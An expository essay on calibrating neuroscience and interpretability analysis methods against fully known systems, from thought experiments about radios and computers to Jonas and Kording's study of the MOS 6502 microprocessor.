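# Testing analysis methods on fully known systems, from microprocessors to small neural networks

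## Why test a method on a system that is already understood

Neuroscientists and mechanistic interpretability researchers both try to explain how many simple, connected units produce complicated behaviour. Neuroscientists study brains, whose units are nerve cells. Mechanistic interpretability researchers study the computations inside trained artificial neural networks, which are computer programs whose units pass numbers to one another along connections with adjustable strengths, called weights. Researchers in both fields record the activity of units, disable some of them, search the recordings for statistical patterns, and infer from the results what the parts do.

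Analysis methods nearly always return a result, and usually there is no known answer to check it against. A neuroscientist who concludes that a group of cells stores the position of a remembered object has no complete description of the brain to confirm it. Artificial networks pose the same problem, because people design only the training. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Feeling that one understands a result does not show that it is right either. In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) cites the philosopher Carl Craver's remark that the pleasure of understanding is often hard to tell from the pleasure of misunderstanding.

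The simplest remedy is to run the method where people already know the answer, and compare. Physicists do this with instruments and call it calibration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998, revised 2023) gives the example of a new spectrometer, a device that splits light into its component wavelengths. Before trusting its readings of an unfamiliar substance, an experimenter can test it on hydrogen, which emits a well-known series of lines. If the spectrometer reproduces those lines, the experimenter has some reason to trust its other readings, and if it doesn't, good reason to doubt them.

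The philosopher Ian Hacking describes an even clearer case in *Representing and Intervening* (1983). Biologists mount specimens on tiny metal grids whose squares are marked with letters. To make a grid, a manufacturer draws a large version in pen and ink, letters the squares, shrinks the drawing photographically and deposits metal on the result. The finished disc is barely visible to the naked eye, but almost any microscope shows the original letters. We know the microscope should show them because people made the grid that way. But the microscope also shows small dark dots in a slice of blood platelet on the same grid. Nobody put those dots there, and the biologist wants to find out whether they are real or a by-product of the microscope.

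### Ground truth and known systems

Ground truth is the correct answer about a system, known independently of the method under test. It takes some care to establish that independence. Hacking admits that manufacturers check their grids with microscopes, so using the grids to test microscopes looks circular. He replies that microscopes built on a dozen unrelated physical processes all show the same letters.

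A known system is one whose parts, connections and operation are fully available to the investigator. Some known systems are designed, which means people decided what every part is for, as with the microprocessor that Jonas and Kording (2017) examined in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* Neural networks can also be designed if they aren't trained in the ordinary way. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes benchmarks in which researchers either compile a simple program into a network's weights, so that the network carries out exactly that program, or train a conventional network under a constraint that forces it to follow an explanation chosen beforehand.

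In a simulated system, the investigator writes equations for a set of model neurons, chooses how strongly each neuron affects the others, and runs the equations to produce artificial recordings. These strengths are the ground truth. The investigator then uses a method for inferring wiring from activity on the recordings alone, and can compare each estimated connection with the true one.

A trained network is a harder case, even though an investigator can read every weight, record every unit on any input, and remove a part and put it back. This access provides complete ground truth for some questions, such as whether one unit connects to another or how many more errors the network makes without a given unit. But it may provide none about what procedure the network follows, because training sets the weights without producing an explanation of them.

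*Mind The Gap* (2025) shows the risk of assuming that a trained network uses the textbook procedure for its task. It compares algorithms that networks have learned with ground-truth versions compiled into weights, and it measures effectiveness (how well the network performs) separately from faithfulness (how closely its internal mechanism resembles the known algorithm). A trained network could perform well without being faithful to the textbook algorithm, so an interpretability method that failed to find that algorithm in the network might be correct.

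### Marr's levels, and an adding machine

Someone can know every part of a system and still not know how it works. The vision scientist David Marr (1982) gave the standard vocabulary for this in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of *Vision*, and explained it with a supermarket cash register.

At the most abstract level, which Marr called computational theory, the question is what the machine does and why. It adds. It adds, and does not multiply, because of what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total, and returning an item cancels its price. Those conditions together define addition. The next level is that of representation and algorithm, meaning how the machine writes numbers and what steps it takes. Most cash registers use decimal digits, start with the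 rightmost column and carry a one whenever a column exceeds nine. Last comes the physical implementation. A child with a pencil may follow the same steps as the register's transistors. (An earlier memo, by Marr and Poggio, *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, listed four levels, with mechanisms and hardware as separate entries.)

Marr stressed that the levels constrain one another only loosely. For example, an adding machine that receives 47 and 38 and displays 85 may have added the columns and carried, or it may have started at 47 and counted up 38 times. An engineer could use the same kind of transistor for either method, so a list of parts would not show which one the machine uses. A record of the voltages also reveals little on its own, because the same voltages can represent different numbers. Six wires in the pattern 100101 represent 37 if the machine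 works in binary, but 25 if it codes each decimal digit separately, as a two (10) followed by a five (0101).

The full wiring diagram does determine the answer, in the sense that only one of these machines has that diagram. But the diagram is a long list of connections, and someone still has to recognise the carry operation in it. Investigators studying a trained network are in much the same position. They have the complete implementation and a fair idea of the task, but they lack the level in between, the algorithm. Marr expected bottom-up work to go badly, and remarked in passing that someone who recorded from single elements of an ordinary computer would be unlikely to discern what any of them did.

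### How a method can fail

Three methods are common in tests on known systems. Lesioning, or ablation, means disabling part of a system to see what behaviour is lost. A tuning curve plots a unit's average activity against a stimulus or output variable, such as the angle of a line on a screen. Functional connectivity analysis looks for statistical dependence between the activities of two parts, which may or may not reflect a physical connection.

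Each can mislead in its own way, even on the adding machine. In the version that works column by column, a wire carries a one from the units to the tens. When this version adds pairs of random numbers, the carry wire is on in 90 per cent of the sums that end in 0, in 80 per cent of those that end in 1, and so on down to none of those that end in 9. (Of the ten pairs of digits whose sum ends in 0, nine add up to ten, and the other is 0 and 0.) Plotting these percentages against the last digit gives a smooth, perfectly repeatable tuning curve. The curve is accurate, but it doesn't show what the wire is for, because the wire changes the tens and has no part in producing the last digit.

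The same numbers show strong functional connectivity between the carry wire and the last digit of the display. An investigator who inferred a physical connection from this would be wrong, at least in a machine where separate circuits compute the digit and the carry from the same two inputs.

Lesioning a component may not reveal what it does. If the carry wire in an adding machine is cut, 41 plus 38 still comes to 79, and somebody who tried only sums like that would conclude that the wire does nothing. On 47 plus 38 the damaged machine displays 75 instead of 85, which shows that the wire matters for some sums but doesn't establish the rule for carrying. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe this as the difference between causal relevance and causal role: an intervention can prove that a component affects behaviour and still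 be consistent with several accounts of what the component does.

Hu and colleagues collect cases of these problems from real laboratories. When experimenters abruptly silence a region of a zebra finch's brain, singing breaks down at once, which suggests that the bird needs the region to sing. But the song returns after permanent damage to the same region, so the bird can sing without it. The sudden silencing had disrupted other circuits downstream. In human vision, researchers can decode the category of a seen object from activity across much of the visual system, but activity in only some of those areas predicts how people actually categorise the object. In the other areas, researchers can decode the category correctly but learn little from this about how people make the judgement.

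The clearest example of a miss comes from mice that had to remember a planned movement during a short delay. Silencing the relevant area in one hemisphere disturbed the preparatory activity, which then quickly recovered. Silencing it in both hemispheres prevented recovery for the rest of the delay. Either side could maintain the plan and restore it in the other, so an experimenter who silenced only one side at a time could easily have concluded that neither was important.

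In the finch and mouse experiments, exposing the mistake depended on somebody happening to think of a second, different experiment. On a known system, the investigator can check the first result directly. Jonas and Kording did this with their chip and found false, uninformative and incomplete results in a single study.

### What a failed or passed test shows

If a method cannot find the known structure of a small machine, even with every part recorded and no noise, we have little reason to trust it to find the unknown structure of a brain. This argument holds only if the known system meets the method's assumptions. Some analyses in neuroscience, for instance, study how random variation in different cells' activity is correlated across trials. Most artificial networks, as Lindsay points out, respond identically each time they receive the same input, so they have no such variation to analyze,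 and finding nothing would reflect a badly chosen test.

Jonas and Kording ask for test systems that violate a method's assumptions in many of the same ways a real brain does. I think this is compatible with the previous demand, which at first looks like its opposite, because the two apply to different tests.

Researchers can check whether a method works under the conditions it was designed for by testing it on a system that satisfies its assumptions. To learn whether it also works under the conditions of actual use, they can test it on a system that violates those assumptions in the ways a brain does.

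Physicists used known signals to test methods of analysis in a dispute over gravitational waves. Joseph Weber claimed to have detected the waves, but six other experiments found none. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Weber's critics fed pulses of known energy into their own detectors and picked them up, while Weber's method of analysis missed such pulses, even when the critics used it. The sociologist Harry Collins objected that a surrogate signal gives no independent reason to think a detector is reliable. His objection would have mattered if real waves differed from the injected pulses in a way that favoured Weber's analysis, for example by lasting longer. But the critics had also searched for longer pulses and run Weber's analysis on their own data, and still found nothing, so it was reasonable to count the missed pulses against Weber.

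Success on a known system shows only that a method can work. Investigators tend to pick test systems with tidy mechanisms, and a method that finds those may do poorly on untidy ones. Lindsay adds that people who already know the answer may steer an analysis towards it without noticing, then credit the method with finding it.

Physicists guard against that last danger by keeping the answer secret. *“Blind injection” stress-tests LIGO and Virgo's search for gravitational waves* describes how a few members of the LIGO Scientific Collaboration could add fake signals to the detectors' data without telling the analysts. On September 16, 2010, a strong signal appeared. The analysts calculated that noise would produce such a coincidence about once in 7,000 years, wrote a paper announcing the discovery, and voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough. On March 14, 2011, they opened an envelope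 and learned that the signal was fake.

The search had found the fake signal at the right time and with a good match to its waveform. However, the analysts had inferred two black holes in the direction of Canis Major, while the envelope specified a black hole and a neutron star in another part of the sky. Within hours they traced the discrepancy to errors in the ground truth, caused by injection software that used an outdated waveform model and had a sign error at one detector. Once they allowed for these two bugs, the analysis gave the right values.

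## The broken radio and other imagined devices

Biologists and neuroscientists have often used thought experiments to argue for calibration. They imagine researchers applying their usual methods to a device that engineers understand, and ask what the researchers would conclude. The best-known versions use a radio or a computer.

### Gregory's howling radio

In the early 1960s the psychologist Richard Gregory used the example of a radio to criticise a common way of reasoning about brain damage. If you take a part out of a radio, the radio may howl, but that doesn't make the part a suppressor of howling. Gregory retells the argument in an interview for Web of Stories. He thought people who study the brain should know something about gadgets, because "the brain is a gadget".

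The missing part might be a resistor that helps set how strongly the radio amplifies the music. A little of the amplifier's output always leaks back to its input, but the leak dies away while the amplification is low. Without the resistor, the amplification rises, the amplifier repeatedly boosts its own leaked output, and the radio howls like a microphone too close to its loudspeaker. Removing a part shows what the rest of the system does without it, and here the howl comes from the amplifier and the leak, which the experimenter never touched.

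Researchers who study brain damage often infer what a damaged region does from the ability that was lost. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* gives the example of the patient H.M., who lost much of his hippocampus and could then hardly form new memories. Researchers inferred that the hippocampus plays a crucial role in acquiring memories. One weakness of such cases is that the damage was not assigned at random, so the patient's brain may already have been unusual. Gregory's objection would apply even to a perfect experiment. An experimenter can repeatedly remove the resistor and put it back, and hear the howling start and stop each time. This proves that the resistor matters but doesn't show what it does.

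The neuropsychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz recalls in *From Effects to Systems in Neuropsychology* (reposted 2017) that researchers widely agreed that a brain region's function is not simply the reverse of whatever goes wrong without that region.

### Lazebnik's biologists

Yuri Lazebnik studied apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves, at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. His field was producing about 10,000 papers a year, and he had come to believe that the more facts biologists learned about such a process, the less they understood it. To find out why, he followed his high school mathematics teacher's advice and tested biologists' approach on a problem with a known solution, a broken transistor radio (*Can a Biologist Fix a Radio?*, Lazebnik 2002). The radio had about a hundred components, comparable to the number of molecules in a fairly complex cellular signalling pathway, and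 like such a pathway it converted one kind of signal into another.

Lazebnik's imagined biologists know only that a radio is a box that should play music. They get a grant, buy many identical working radios, open them and sort the parts into families by shape and colour. They also test whether repainting the parts affects the sound. A few people with trained ears hear a slight distortion, and the work leads to many publications.

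The researchers make better progress by removing components one at a time, or by shooting radios with metal particles and examining the ones that malfunction. A lucky researcher finds a wire whose loss stops the music. The wire leads to a long extendable object, which they name the Most Important Component. Then a graduate student elsewhere discovers a graphite object, shows that some radios need it and can do without the extendable one, and calls it the Really Important Component. The two camps argue until somebody finds a switch that determines which object a radio needs, and the switch is named the Undoubtedly Most Important Component.

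An engineer would probably recognise two aerials for different wavebands and the switch that selects between them. All the removal experiments in the story give correct results, but they seem to conflict because nobody recorded the position of the switch. The names are misleading because each describes the effect of removing a part under one switch setting as if it were a permanent property of that part.

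Lazebnik asks whether the biologists could repair the radio once they had catalogued every component, every connection and the effect of every removal. They could replace a visibly damaged part, such as a cylinder that is red in working radios but has turned black and smells of burnt paint. But his old radio also had adjustable components, and a radio with several of these out of tune has the same parts and connections as one that plays. Lazebnik compares the biologists' chances of fixing it to those of a monkey typing out a poem by Burns. Suppose three components have 20 settings each and the radio plays only when all three are right. There are 8,000 combinations, and correcting one component alone produces no music, so the biologists can't tell that it helped.

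A trained repairman could fix this radio, and Lazebnik attributes the difference to language. Engineers draw circuits in standard symbols and give the value of each component, such as a capacitor's capacitance, so they can calculate what the circuit should do and recognise an amplifier in a device they have never seen. Biologists draw a favourite protein in the middle of a page and connect it to everything else with two-way arrows. They write that a balance between two groups of proteins "appears to control" whether a cell survives, but they don't say how much of each is needed, so no measurement could contradict the claim.

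He expected colleagues to reply that cells are too complex for engineers' methods. He answered that an approach that works badly on a simple system is unlikely to work better on a complicated one, and that a system seems complex partly because the observer doesn't understand it, as the inside of a radio does to most biologists. To those who said biologists knew too little to write equations, he pointed out that biochemists used to calculate the rate of a process and then measure it. When the two figures disagreed, they knew something was missing, and sometimes found a new enzyme.

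Lazebnik's diagnosis, that biologists lack a formal language, is less convincing than his story. Besides a notation, the repairman knows what a radio is for and how circuits behave, and he often has the manufacturer's diagram. Lazebnik admits in a caption that the diagram of his own radio was lost, and says this is partly why the radio was still broken. A formal language would help biologists state a hypothesis precisely, but they would still have to think of it.

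### Repair as a criterion of understanding

Asking whether someone can fix a device gives other people a way to observe their understanding, instead of relying on their feeling that they understand it. But the test is too easy in some cases. A person who swaps a burnt cylinder for a fresh one passes without knowing what the cylinder does, and anyone can repair a radio by replacing everything inside the case. In other cases the test is too hard, as with astronomers who can explain why a star is fading but can't do anything about it.

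Gurushankar and Grover (2021), in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, tried to make the criterion exact. They model a circuit as a finite network of nodes. Each node stores a symbol and, at every time step, computes a new one from its own symbol, the symbols of the nodes that feed into it and, in some cases, an outside input symbol. A single intervention changes the function that one node computes at one time step. An investigator has reverse engineered the circuit if, for any of a range of desired behaviours, they can supply a smallest set of interventions that produces that behaviour.

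Requiring the smallest set of interventions rules out replacing the whole device. Gurushankar and Grover also rule out brute force. The investigator must supply a computer program of limited length that finds the interventions, and the program may test only a few changes on the circuit itself. For instance, making the adding machine described earlier add each column separately, without carrying, requires disabling only the carry wire. A person who understands the machine can name that wire at once, while someone with only a table of its inputs and outputs might have to rebuild the machine.

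Gurushankar and Grover proved that, under this definition, no general method of reverse engineering can exist, even for investigators who can read the full description of the circuit. Their proof relies on Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can correctly decide, for every other program, whether that program's behaviour has some given property. Particular circuits can still be understood in this sense, and Gurushankar and Grover solve several simple ones, including a toy version of the brain's reward network.

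### Brown's computer

Lazebnik wrote about molecular biology. Joshua Brown's *The Tale of the Neuroscientists and the Computer* (2014) applies the same idea to his own field, neuroscience, and imagines one specialist after another studying an ordinary computer.

An EEG researcher, who normally records voltages from the scalp, fits her electrode cap to the computer's main circuit board. She finds that voltages around the disk controller rise when the computer uses its hard disk, and that the central processor's activity increases with the demand for computation.

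Imaging researchers want to see finer detail, so they build a camera that measures the heat from each component. At first they report which parts warm up during which tasks. Then they decide they must study networks, and find that heavier file use warms the processor, memory, disk controller and disk together. The processor's activity correlates with that of so many other parts that they call it a hub. One of them studies idle computers and finds a resting network. The idle machines are in fact moving data between memory and disk and checking their own temperature. The pattern varies between computers, and he can use it to predict their speed and memory capacity.

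A neurophysiologist complains that nobody knows what the individual circuits do. He pushes a fine electrode into the processor in steps of a hundredth of a millimetre and finds a point that tends to be active for certain numbers. The point carries a single binary digit in the arithmetic unit. In ordinary binary notation, for example, the wire for the fours place is on for the numbers 4 to 7, off for 8 to 11 and on again for 12 to 15, which could look like a weak preference for some numbers. He announces that he has found an area that represents numbers. He is right, but he doesn't know the code that produces the preference or how the unit adds.

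A neuropsychologist comes last and points out that none of these recordings proves that a part is necessary. She collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows, selects the few with a specific fault in their video output, and finds that the damage overlaps on the video card.

Brown argues that these researchers have asked which parts are active during which task, when they should have asked what mechanism would reproduce both the behaviour and the activity. Neuroscience does have mathematical models, he says, but they are fragmented and leave large gaps. He wants a shared framework like circuit theory in engineering, experimenters who know enough about modelling to use it, and experiments that could rule out a specific mechanism.

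Brown sets a higher standard than Lazebnik. His imaging researchers compare 25 working computers with 25 that have broken disk controllers, and learn to diagnose the fault in other machines. They could presumably then repair a computer by replacing its controller. Brown doesn't think this is enough, and paraphrases the physicist Richard Feynman's view that people who cannot recreate a thing may not have understood it.

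### What an imagined test can establish

Lazebnik and Brown each chose a device and invented the researchers who studied it, so the researchers were bound to fail in the way the story required. Lazebnik assumes his biologists know nothing about radios and pay little attention to physics. Brown's specialists never suggest a mechanism and test it, though real physiologists have done so. Brown's own list of models includes the Hodgkin–Huxley equations for the electrical impulse in a nerve, which Hodgkin and Huxley based on their measurements of currents across the nerve's membrane.

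This objection does little to weaken Gregory's argument. He only had to show that an inference can fail, and one possible radio is enough for that. But Lazebnik and Brown predict how whole fields of research would fare, and a story cannot show how often real researchers would go wrong.

Breaking things to learn how they work has also been more successful in biology than the radio example suggests. Geneticists found central genes of apoptosis, which Lazebnik studies, by damaging worm genes at random and looking for animals in which cells that normally die had survived. Brown himself credits molecular biology with many, if not all, of the drugs on the market.

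Lesions have also overturned theories of the brain. Karl Lashley, the dominant figure in the field when Weiskrantz was a student, held that outside the sensory and motor areas only the size of an injury mattered. Karl Pribram and Mortimer Mishkin then found that damage to one region of the monkey's temporal lobe impaired only visual learning and memory, while damage to the parietal lobe affected tasks that relied on touch. Later, psychologists abandoned diagrams in which all memories passed through a short-term store to reach a long-term one, because some patients had lost only the short-term store and others only the long-term one. In both cases researchers already had a theory that predicted the effects of damage, and the actual effects contradicted it. Lazebnik's biologists have no such theory to test, so removing parts can only add to their catalogue.

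### The sand mouse

In 2000, John Hopfield of Princeton University and Carlos Brody of New York University simulated a small piece of the brain of an imaginary animal, which they named *Mus silicium*, or sand mouse. They challenged other researchers to work out how it recognised a spoken word.

According to Princeton University's *Neuroscience Contest Prompts "Thinking About Thinking"* (2000), the model had 800 neurons. After hearing the word "one" a single time, it could tell later recordings of "one" from similar-sounding words, even when the speaker talked quickly or slowly or there was background noise. Hopfield and Brody published data on the animal's anatomy and the electrical activity of its cells, but kept the principle to themselves. Visitors to their website could also run experiments by uploading a sound, such as a voice or a pure tone, and the organisers posted the model's response.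 Bioprocess Online (2000) reported in late October that visitors had already run a few hundred experiments.

Contestants had until December 1 to complete one of two tasks described by HPCwire (2000). They could explain how the mouse recognised "one", or use the same number of neurons and the same principle to give it a new behaviour. The second task comes close to Feynman's standard, since it required building something that worked.

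The hidden principle concerned the timing of spikes, the brief electrical signals that neurons send one another. In the conventional view, a neuron conveys information by how fast it fires. Measuring a rate takes several spikes, just as taking a person's pulse takes 10 or 15 seconds. Hopfield reasoned that neurons sensitive to the timing of individual spikes could compute faster and do more. An analyst who averaged each neuron's activity over many trials, as people do to plot a tuning curve, could easily have blurred this timing.

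David MacKay's group at the University of Cambridge won first place, and Benjamin Rahn, a graduate student at the California Institute of Technology, came second. Times Higher Education's *UK Physicists Crack Mouse Brain Puzzle* (2000) reported that the Cambridge physicists needed only an hour. Brody said that both winners had shown how deduction led to the answer "and only to this answer". If so, the mouse was identifiable, meaning that the available data could single out one explanation.

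Hopfield said he and Brody set the puzzle for a serious reason. He thought too few biologists try to deduce broad principles from the facts they already have, and that hunting for new data can distract them from trying. Outsiders solved the puzzle in an hour, which is good evidence that existing facts are sometimes enough. But the contestants had help that neuroscientists never get, because two people who knew the answer had chosen what to publish, and everyone knew there was a single principle to find. Hopfield thought real brains probably work in a similar way, but he had no direct evidence for this.

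The contest also let people reason however they liked, so we cannot tell from the Cambridge group's success whether lesions, tuning curves or correlations would have led to the principle. To find that out, someone had to apply the standard methods to a known device and compare the results with the truth, as Jonas and Kording later did with a microprocessor.

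## The MOS 6502 experiment

Jonas and Kording chose the MOS 6502, a processor that went on sale in 1975 and, in various versions, ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and the Atari 2600 games console. They wanted to get around a circular problem that Jonas describes on his page about the project, *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*. Neuroscientists can't tell whether their analysis methods will work on huge recordings of brain activity because nobody has those recordings yet, and without tested methods they can't tell whether the recordings would be useful. A simulated chip provides unlimited recordings immediately, and engineers can explain it at every level, from a single transistor to the software.

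### How the chip works

The 6502 runs a program by repeatedly fetching a number from memory, decoding it as an instruction, and carrying it out. For example, a program that adds 47 and 38 can begin with the numbers 169, 47, 24, 105 and 38. The number 169 means "put the next number in the accumulator", 24 means "clear any carry left over from an earlier sum", and 105 means "add the next number to the accumulator".

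The accumulator is a register, a small store inside the chip that holds eight binary digits. Programmers use two other registers, X and Y, mostly for counting and computing memory addresses. A register called S keeps track of temporary values, and a few status bits record facts about recent results, such as whether a sum was zero.

The decoder turns each instruction into signals that open and close paths between these parts. For the instruction 105, it connects the accumulator and the incoming number to the arithmetic logic unit, which contains a row of eight one-bit adders. Each adder receives one digit of each number and a carry from its neighbour, and produces one digit of the answer and a new carry. Adding 00101111 (47) and 00100110 (38) this way gives 01010101 (85). An adder consists of logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. A transistor on this chip works as a switch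 with three terminals, where a high voltage on one terminal connects the other two.

A clock signal with two alternating phases synchronizes the parts. A read-write signal determines whether the memory supplies a number or stores one.

Jonas and Kording used this description, which most computer science undergraduates learn, as their standard for a satisfying understanding of the chip. It explains how simple parts combine into larger ones, with little mention of individual transistors.

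### A wiring diagram from a microscope

Cox (2011) reports in *The MOS 6502 and the Best Layout Guy in the World* that the original paper designs of the 6502 are long gone. James, Silverman and Silverman therefore had to recover the design from the chips themselves, as they describe in *Visualizing a classic CPU in action* (2010). They stripped the casings with hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon in 72 adjoining images, traced each layer with software and by hand, and converted the tracing into a netlist of 3,510 transistors. Neuroscientists reconstruct connectomes from microscope images of tissue in much the same way.

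Mistakes in a netlist recovered this way would make it poor ground truth, but Cox reports only eight errors in about 20,000 components, and the team caught them all while tracing. The team also traced the chip that connects the Atari to a television, simulated the two chips together, and ran real Atari games. A processor with many wiring errors would be unlikely to run a game, so this is good evidence that the netlist is correct, at least for the parts that games use. The images did not show another 1,018 transistors, which hold wires at a high voltage unless something connects the wires to ground, so the team inferred these transistors from the rest of the circuit.

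Jonas and Kording used a faster version of the simulator, which still ran only about 1,000 clock cycles a second, roughly a thousandth of the real chip's speed. It gave them the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, without noise.

The experiment used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, in place of an animal's behaviours. It left out a fourth, Asteroids, which did not reliably produce a picture. Each simulation covered ten seconds of a game with nobody playing, because the simulator was too slow and nobody had reconstructed the hardware for the joystick. The recordings therefore show the processor starting a game and drawing a few hundred frames.

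### Sorting transistors by their wiring

The first analysis used only the netlist. Anatomists sort nerve cells into types partly by what they connect to, and Jonas and Kording (2015), in *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics*, had developed an algorithm that does this automatically. The algorithm assumes that every cell belongs to one hidden type, and that the probability *p* of a connection between two cells depends only on their types and on the distance *d* between them:

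*p* = *p*min + (*p*max − *p*min) / (1 + e^((*d* − *μ*)/*λ*))

For each pair of types, *μ* is the distance at which the probability is halfway between its upper and lower limits, and *λ* sets how gradually the probability falls with distance. The algorithm searches for the number of types, the membership of each type and the values of *μ* and *λ* that best account for the wiring.

The algorithm recovered the correct types from artificial wiring diagrams that fitted these assumptions. It sorted 950 mouse retina cells into groups that matched the anatomists' broad classes, but it merged many of their 71 finer types. It did poorly on artificial diagrams in which the cells varied continuously instead of falling into distinct types.

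Jonas and Kording ran the grouping method on the part of the 6502 that contains the registers X, Y and S. The transistors in one of the resulting groups store data under the control of the clock. Those in two others serve mostly as inverters, which turn a high voltage into a low one and a low voltage into a high one. Another group controls whether the registers take numbers from a shared set of wires, called a bus, or put numbers onto it.

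In 2015 Jonas and Kording presented their grouping of the 6502's transistors as a success, because a computer architect would recognise the groups. In 2017 they reprinted the result and called it "superficially impressive". They pointed out that all 3,510 transistors are of one physical type, and that the groups reflect a complicated mixture of local and global wiring.

The earlier verdict on the algorithm seems fairer, because identical switches can do different jobs and these groups correspond to real ones. But the algorithm returned the groups without labels, and Jonas and Kording used schematics of the chip to find out what each group was for. Neuroscientists have no schematics like these for a brain. The groups also don't show how the registers and the adders work together to carry out an instruction.

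### Breaking one transistor at a time

For the lesion study, Jonas and Kording damaged each transistor in turn and tried to start each game. Damage to 1,565 transistors had no effect on any game, and damage to 1,560 stopped all three. Another 200 were fatal to two games and 186 to only one. (These counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

Jonas and Kording argue that it would be "grossly misleading" to call any of the 186 a "Donkey Kong transistor", even if the chip needs it for Donkey Kong and for neither of the other games, because the transistors implement simple functions such as addition.

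A general-purpose part of a chip can look specific to one game. Suppose a simplified chip runs three games, each of which has to clear 20 memory cells before it draws anything and needs a register to count them. The first game's programmer counts in register Y, while the other two programmers count in X. One transistor connects Y to the bus, and it normally switches on only when an instruction puts a number into Y. If the transistor sticks on, whatever passes along the bus overwrites the count in Y, so the first game never finishes clearing the memory. The other two games start normally.

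The transistor in this example lets numbers into the Y register. Only the first game needs it, but it has nothing to do with that game's characters or rules. If the second programmer had happened to count in Y too, the second game would also have failed.

In a May 2016 preprint, Jonas and Kording wrote that one might conclude such transistors were "uniquely responsible" for a game. In the published paper, they changed this to "uniquely necessary", which is accurate for these three programs. "Responsible" implies that the transistor has a special role in the game, which a lesion cannot establish.

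The counts also depend on how Jonas and Kording defined damage and failure. Their "lesion" forced a transistor's input high, which left it permanently on, more like a nerve cell that can't stop firing than a dead one. In one common kind of gate, any of several transistors can connect the output wire to ground. A transistor that is stuck on holds the output low whatever the others do, while a missing transistor only makes the gate ignore one input. Some of the 1,560 transistors may therefore have stopped every game because being stuck on disrupted the circuits around them, and removing them instead could give different counts.

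Loss of function meant that the system failed to draw the first frame. If a transistor matters only for an instruction that a game first uses in its second frame, it counts among the 1,565 with no effect.

In *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (2016), Jonas told Science News that the gap between knowing that a broken transistor stops a game and understanding how that transistor helps the chip compute is "incredibly vast". He and Kording thought lesions would have revealed more if the processor had repeated a single operation, such as the same sum at every step. In the simplified chip, if a program only put numbers into Y, its failure would immediately link the damaged transistor to that operation.

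### Transistors that seem to prefer a brightness

Physiologists plot tuning curves from spikes, so Jonas and Kording counted each time a transistor switched from off to on as a spike. They added up each transistor's spikes over the previous 100 time steps and plotted the average against the luminance, or brightness, of the most recently displayed pixel. They used Space Invaders because it gave the most even spread of luminance values, though each game shows only a few colours.

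A small number of transistors were strongly tuned. Some were most active at one brightness and less active on either side of it, and others had more complicated curves. Jonas and Kording showed five examples, but knew from the chip's design that none was directly related to the pixel's brightness.

They suspected that the tuning came from differences between stages of the game. A program might run one loop while it draws dark sky and another while it draws bright invaders. Any transistor that switches more often in the second loop will seem tuned to bright pixels, even if it only helps to count lines. As with the carry wire in the adding machine, the curve is accurate but is little help in working out what the part is for.

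In slides for a talk on the study, Kording (*What kinds of algorithms would it take for a neuroscientist to understand a microprocessor?*, 2016) suggested running many programs and relating each transistor's activity to instructions instead of pixels. That would probably work better, but an investigator would first have to know that the chip follows instructions.

### Words of 64 transistors

In spike-word analysis, the investigator records which of many units are active at each moment as a string of ones and zeros, called a word, and then studies how often different words occur. Jonas and Kording applied this method to 64 transistors with close to average activity during the first 100 milliseconds of Space Invaders. Most pairs were very weakly correlated, as if the transistors acted independently. But when the researchers shuffled the data to simulate independence, the shuffled data badly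 mispredicted how many transistors switched on together.

Weak correlations can have a large combined effect because there are so many pairs. Suppose 64 units are equally active and every pair has a correlation of 0.05. The variance in the number of units active at once is then 1 + 63 × 0.05, or about four, times what it would be if the units were independent.

Neuroscientists have found weak pairwise correlations and strong collective ones in nerve cells, and often hope that this combination will reveal how the cells interact. The chip produced very similar statistics from simple, known interactions, so an investigator could not tell from the statistics alone what kind of interaction produced them.

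### Brain-like rhythms

An electrode placed among nerve cells records the combined activity of the cells around it, known as the local field potential. Jonas and Kording imitated this by adding up the switching of transistors around a point and smoothing the total over time. They gave less weight to transistors farther from the point, using a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a millimetre. The chip is only about four millimetres across, so each simulated electrode covered a sizeable part of it.

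The resulting signals looked quite like recordings from a brain. Their power roughly followed a power law, falling by about the same factor each time the frequency doubled. Different regions also had their own rhythms. Neuroscientists often read a power law as a sign of self-organised criticality, in which a system keeps itself at the boundary between two kinds of behaviour. Some also treat regional rhythms as clues to how brain regions communicate.

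There is little reason to think the processor is in a critical state, and its rhythms are by-products of the computation. For instance, a loop of instructions that takes 50 clock cycles can produce a rhythm with that period in every part of the processor the loop uses. Adding an instruction that does nothing changes the rhythm's frequency but not the loop's result.

Jonas and Kording had expected much sharper peaks at particular frequencies. The chip produced this varied spectrum with a single kind of element, though a biologist who saw such a spectrum in a brain might attribute it to the brain's many kinds of cells and chemical signals.

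### Granger causality

Granger causality is a way of inferring influence from prediction. A signal *X* "Granger-causes" a signal *Y* if the past of *X* improves predictions of *Y* beyond what *Y*'s own past allows. The investigator fits two models to the data:

*Y*(*t*) = *a*₁*Y*(*t*−1) + … + *a*ₖ*Y*(*t*−*k*) + error₁

*Y*(*t*) = *c*₁*Y*(*t*−1) + … + *c*ₖ*Y*(*t*−*k*) + *b*₁*X*(*t*−1) + … + *b*ₖ*X*(*t*−*k*) + error₂

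The usual measure is the logarithm of the ratio of the variance of error₁ to the variance of error₂. It is zero if *X* doesn't help and grows as *X* helps more.

A link of this kind need not be physical. *The Giant Hippocampus* (Seol, 2026) lists other explanations, including indirect pathways, measurement noise and an unrecorded common driver. If a hidden part triggers region A after one time step and region B after three, at irregular intervals, the past of A will predict B even though neither affects the other. Jonas and Kording used a conditional version of the method, in which both models also include the past of the other recorded regions. This guards against a common driver only if it was recorded.

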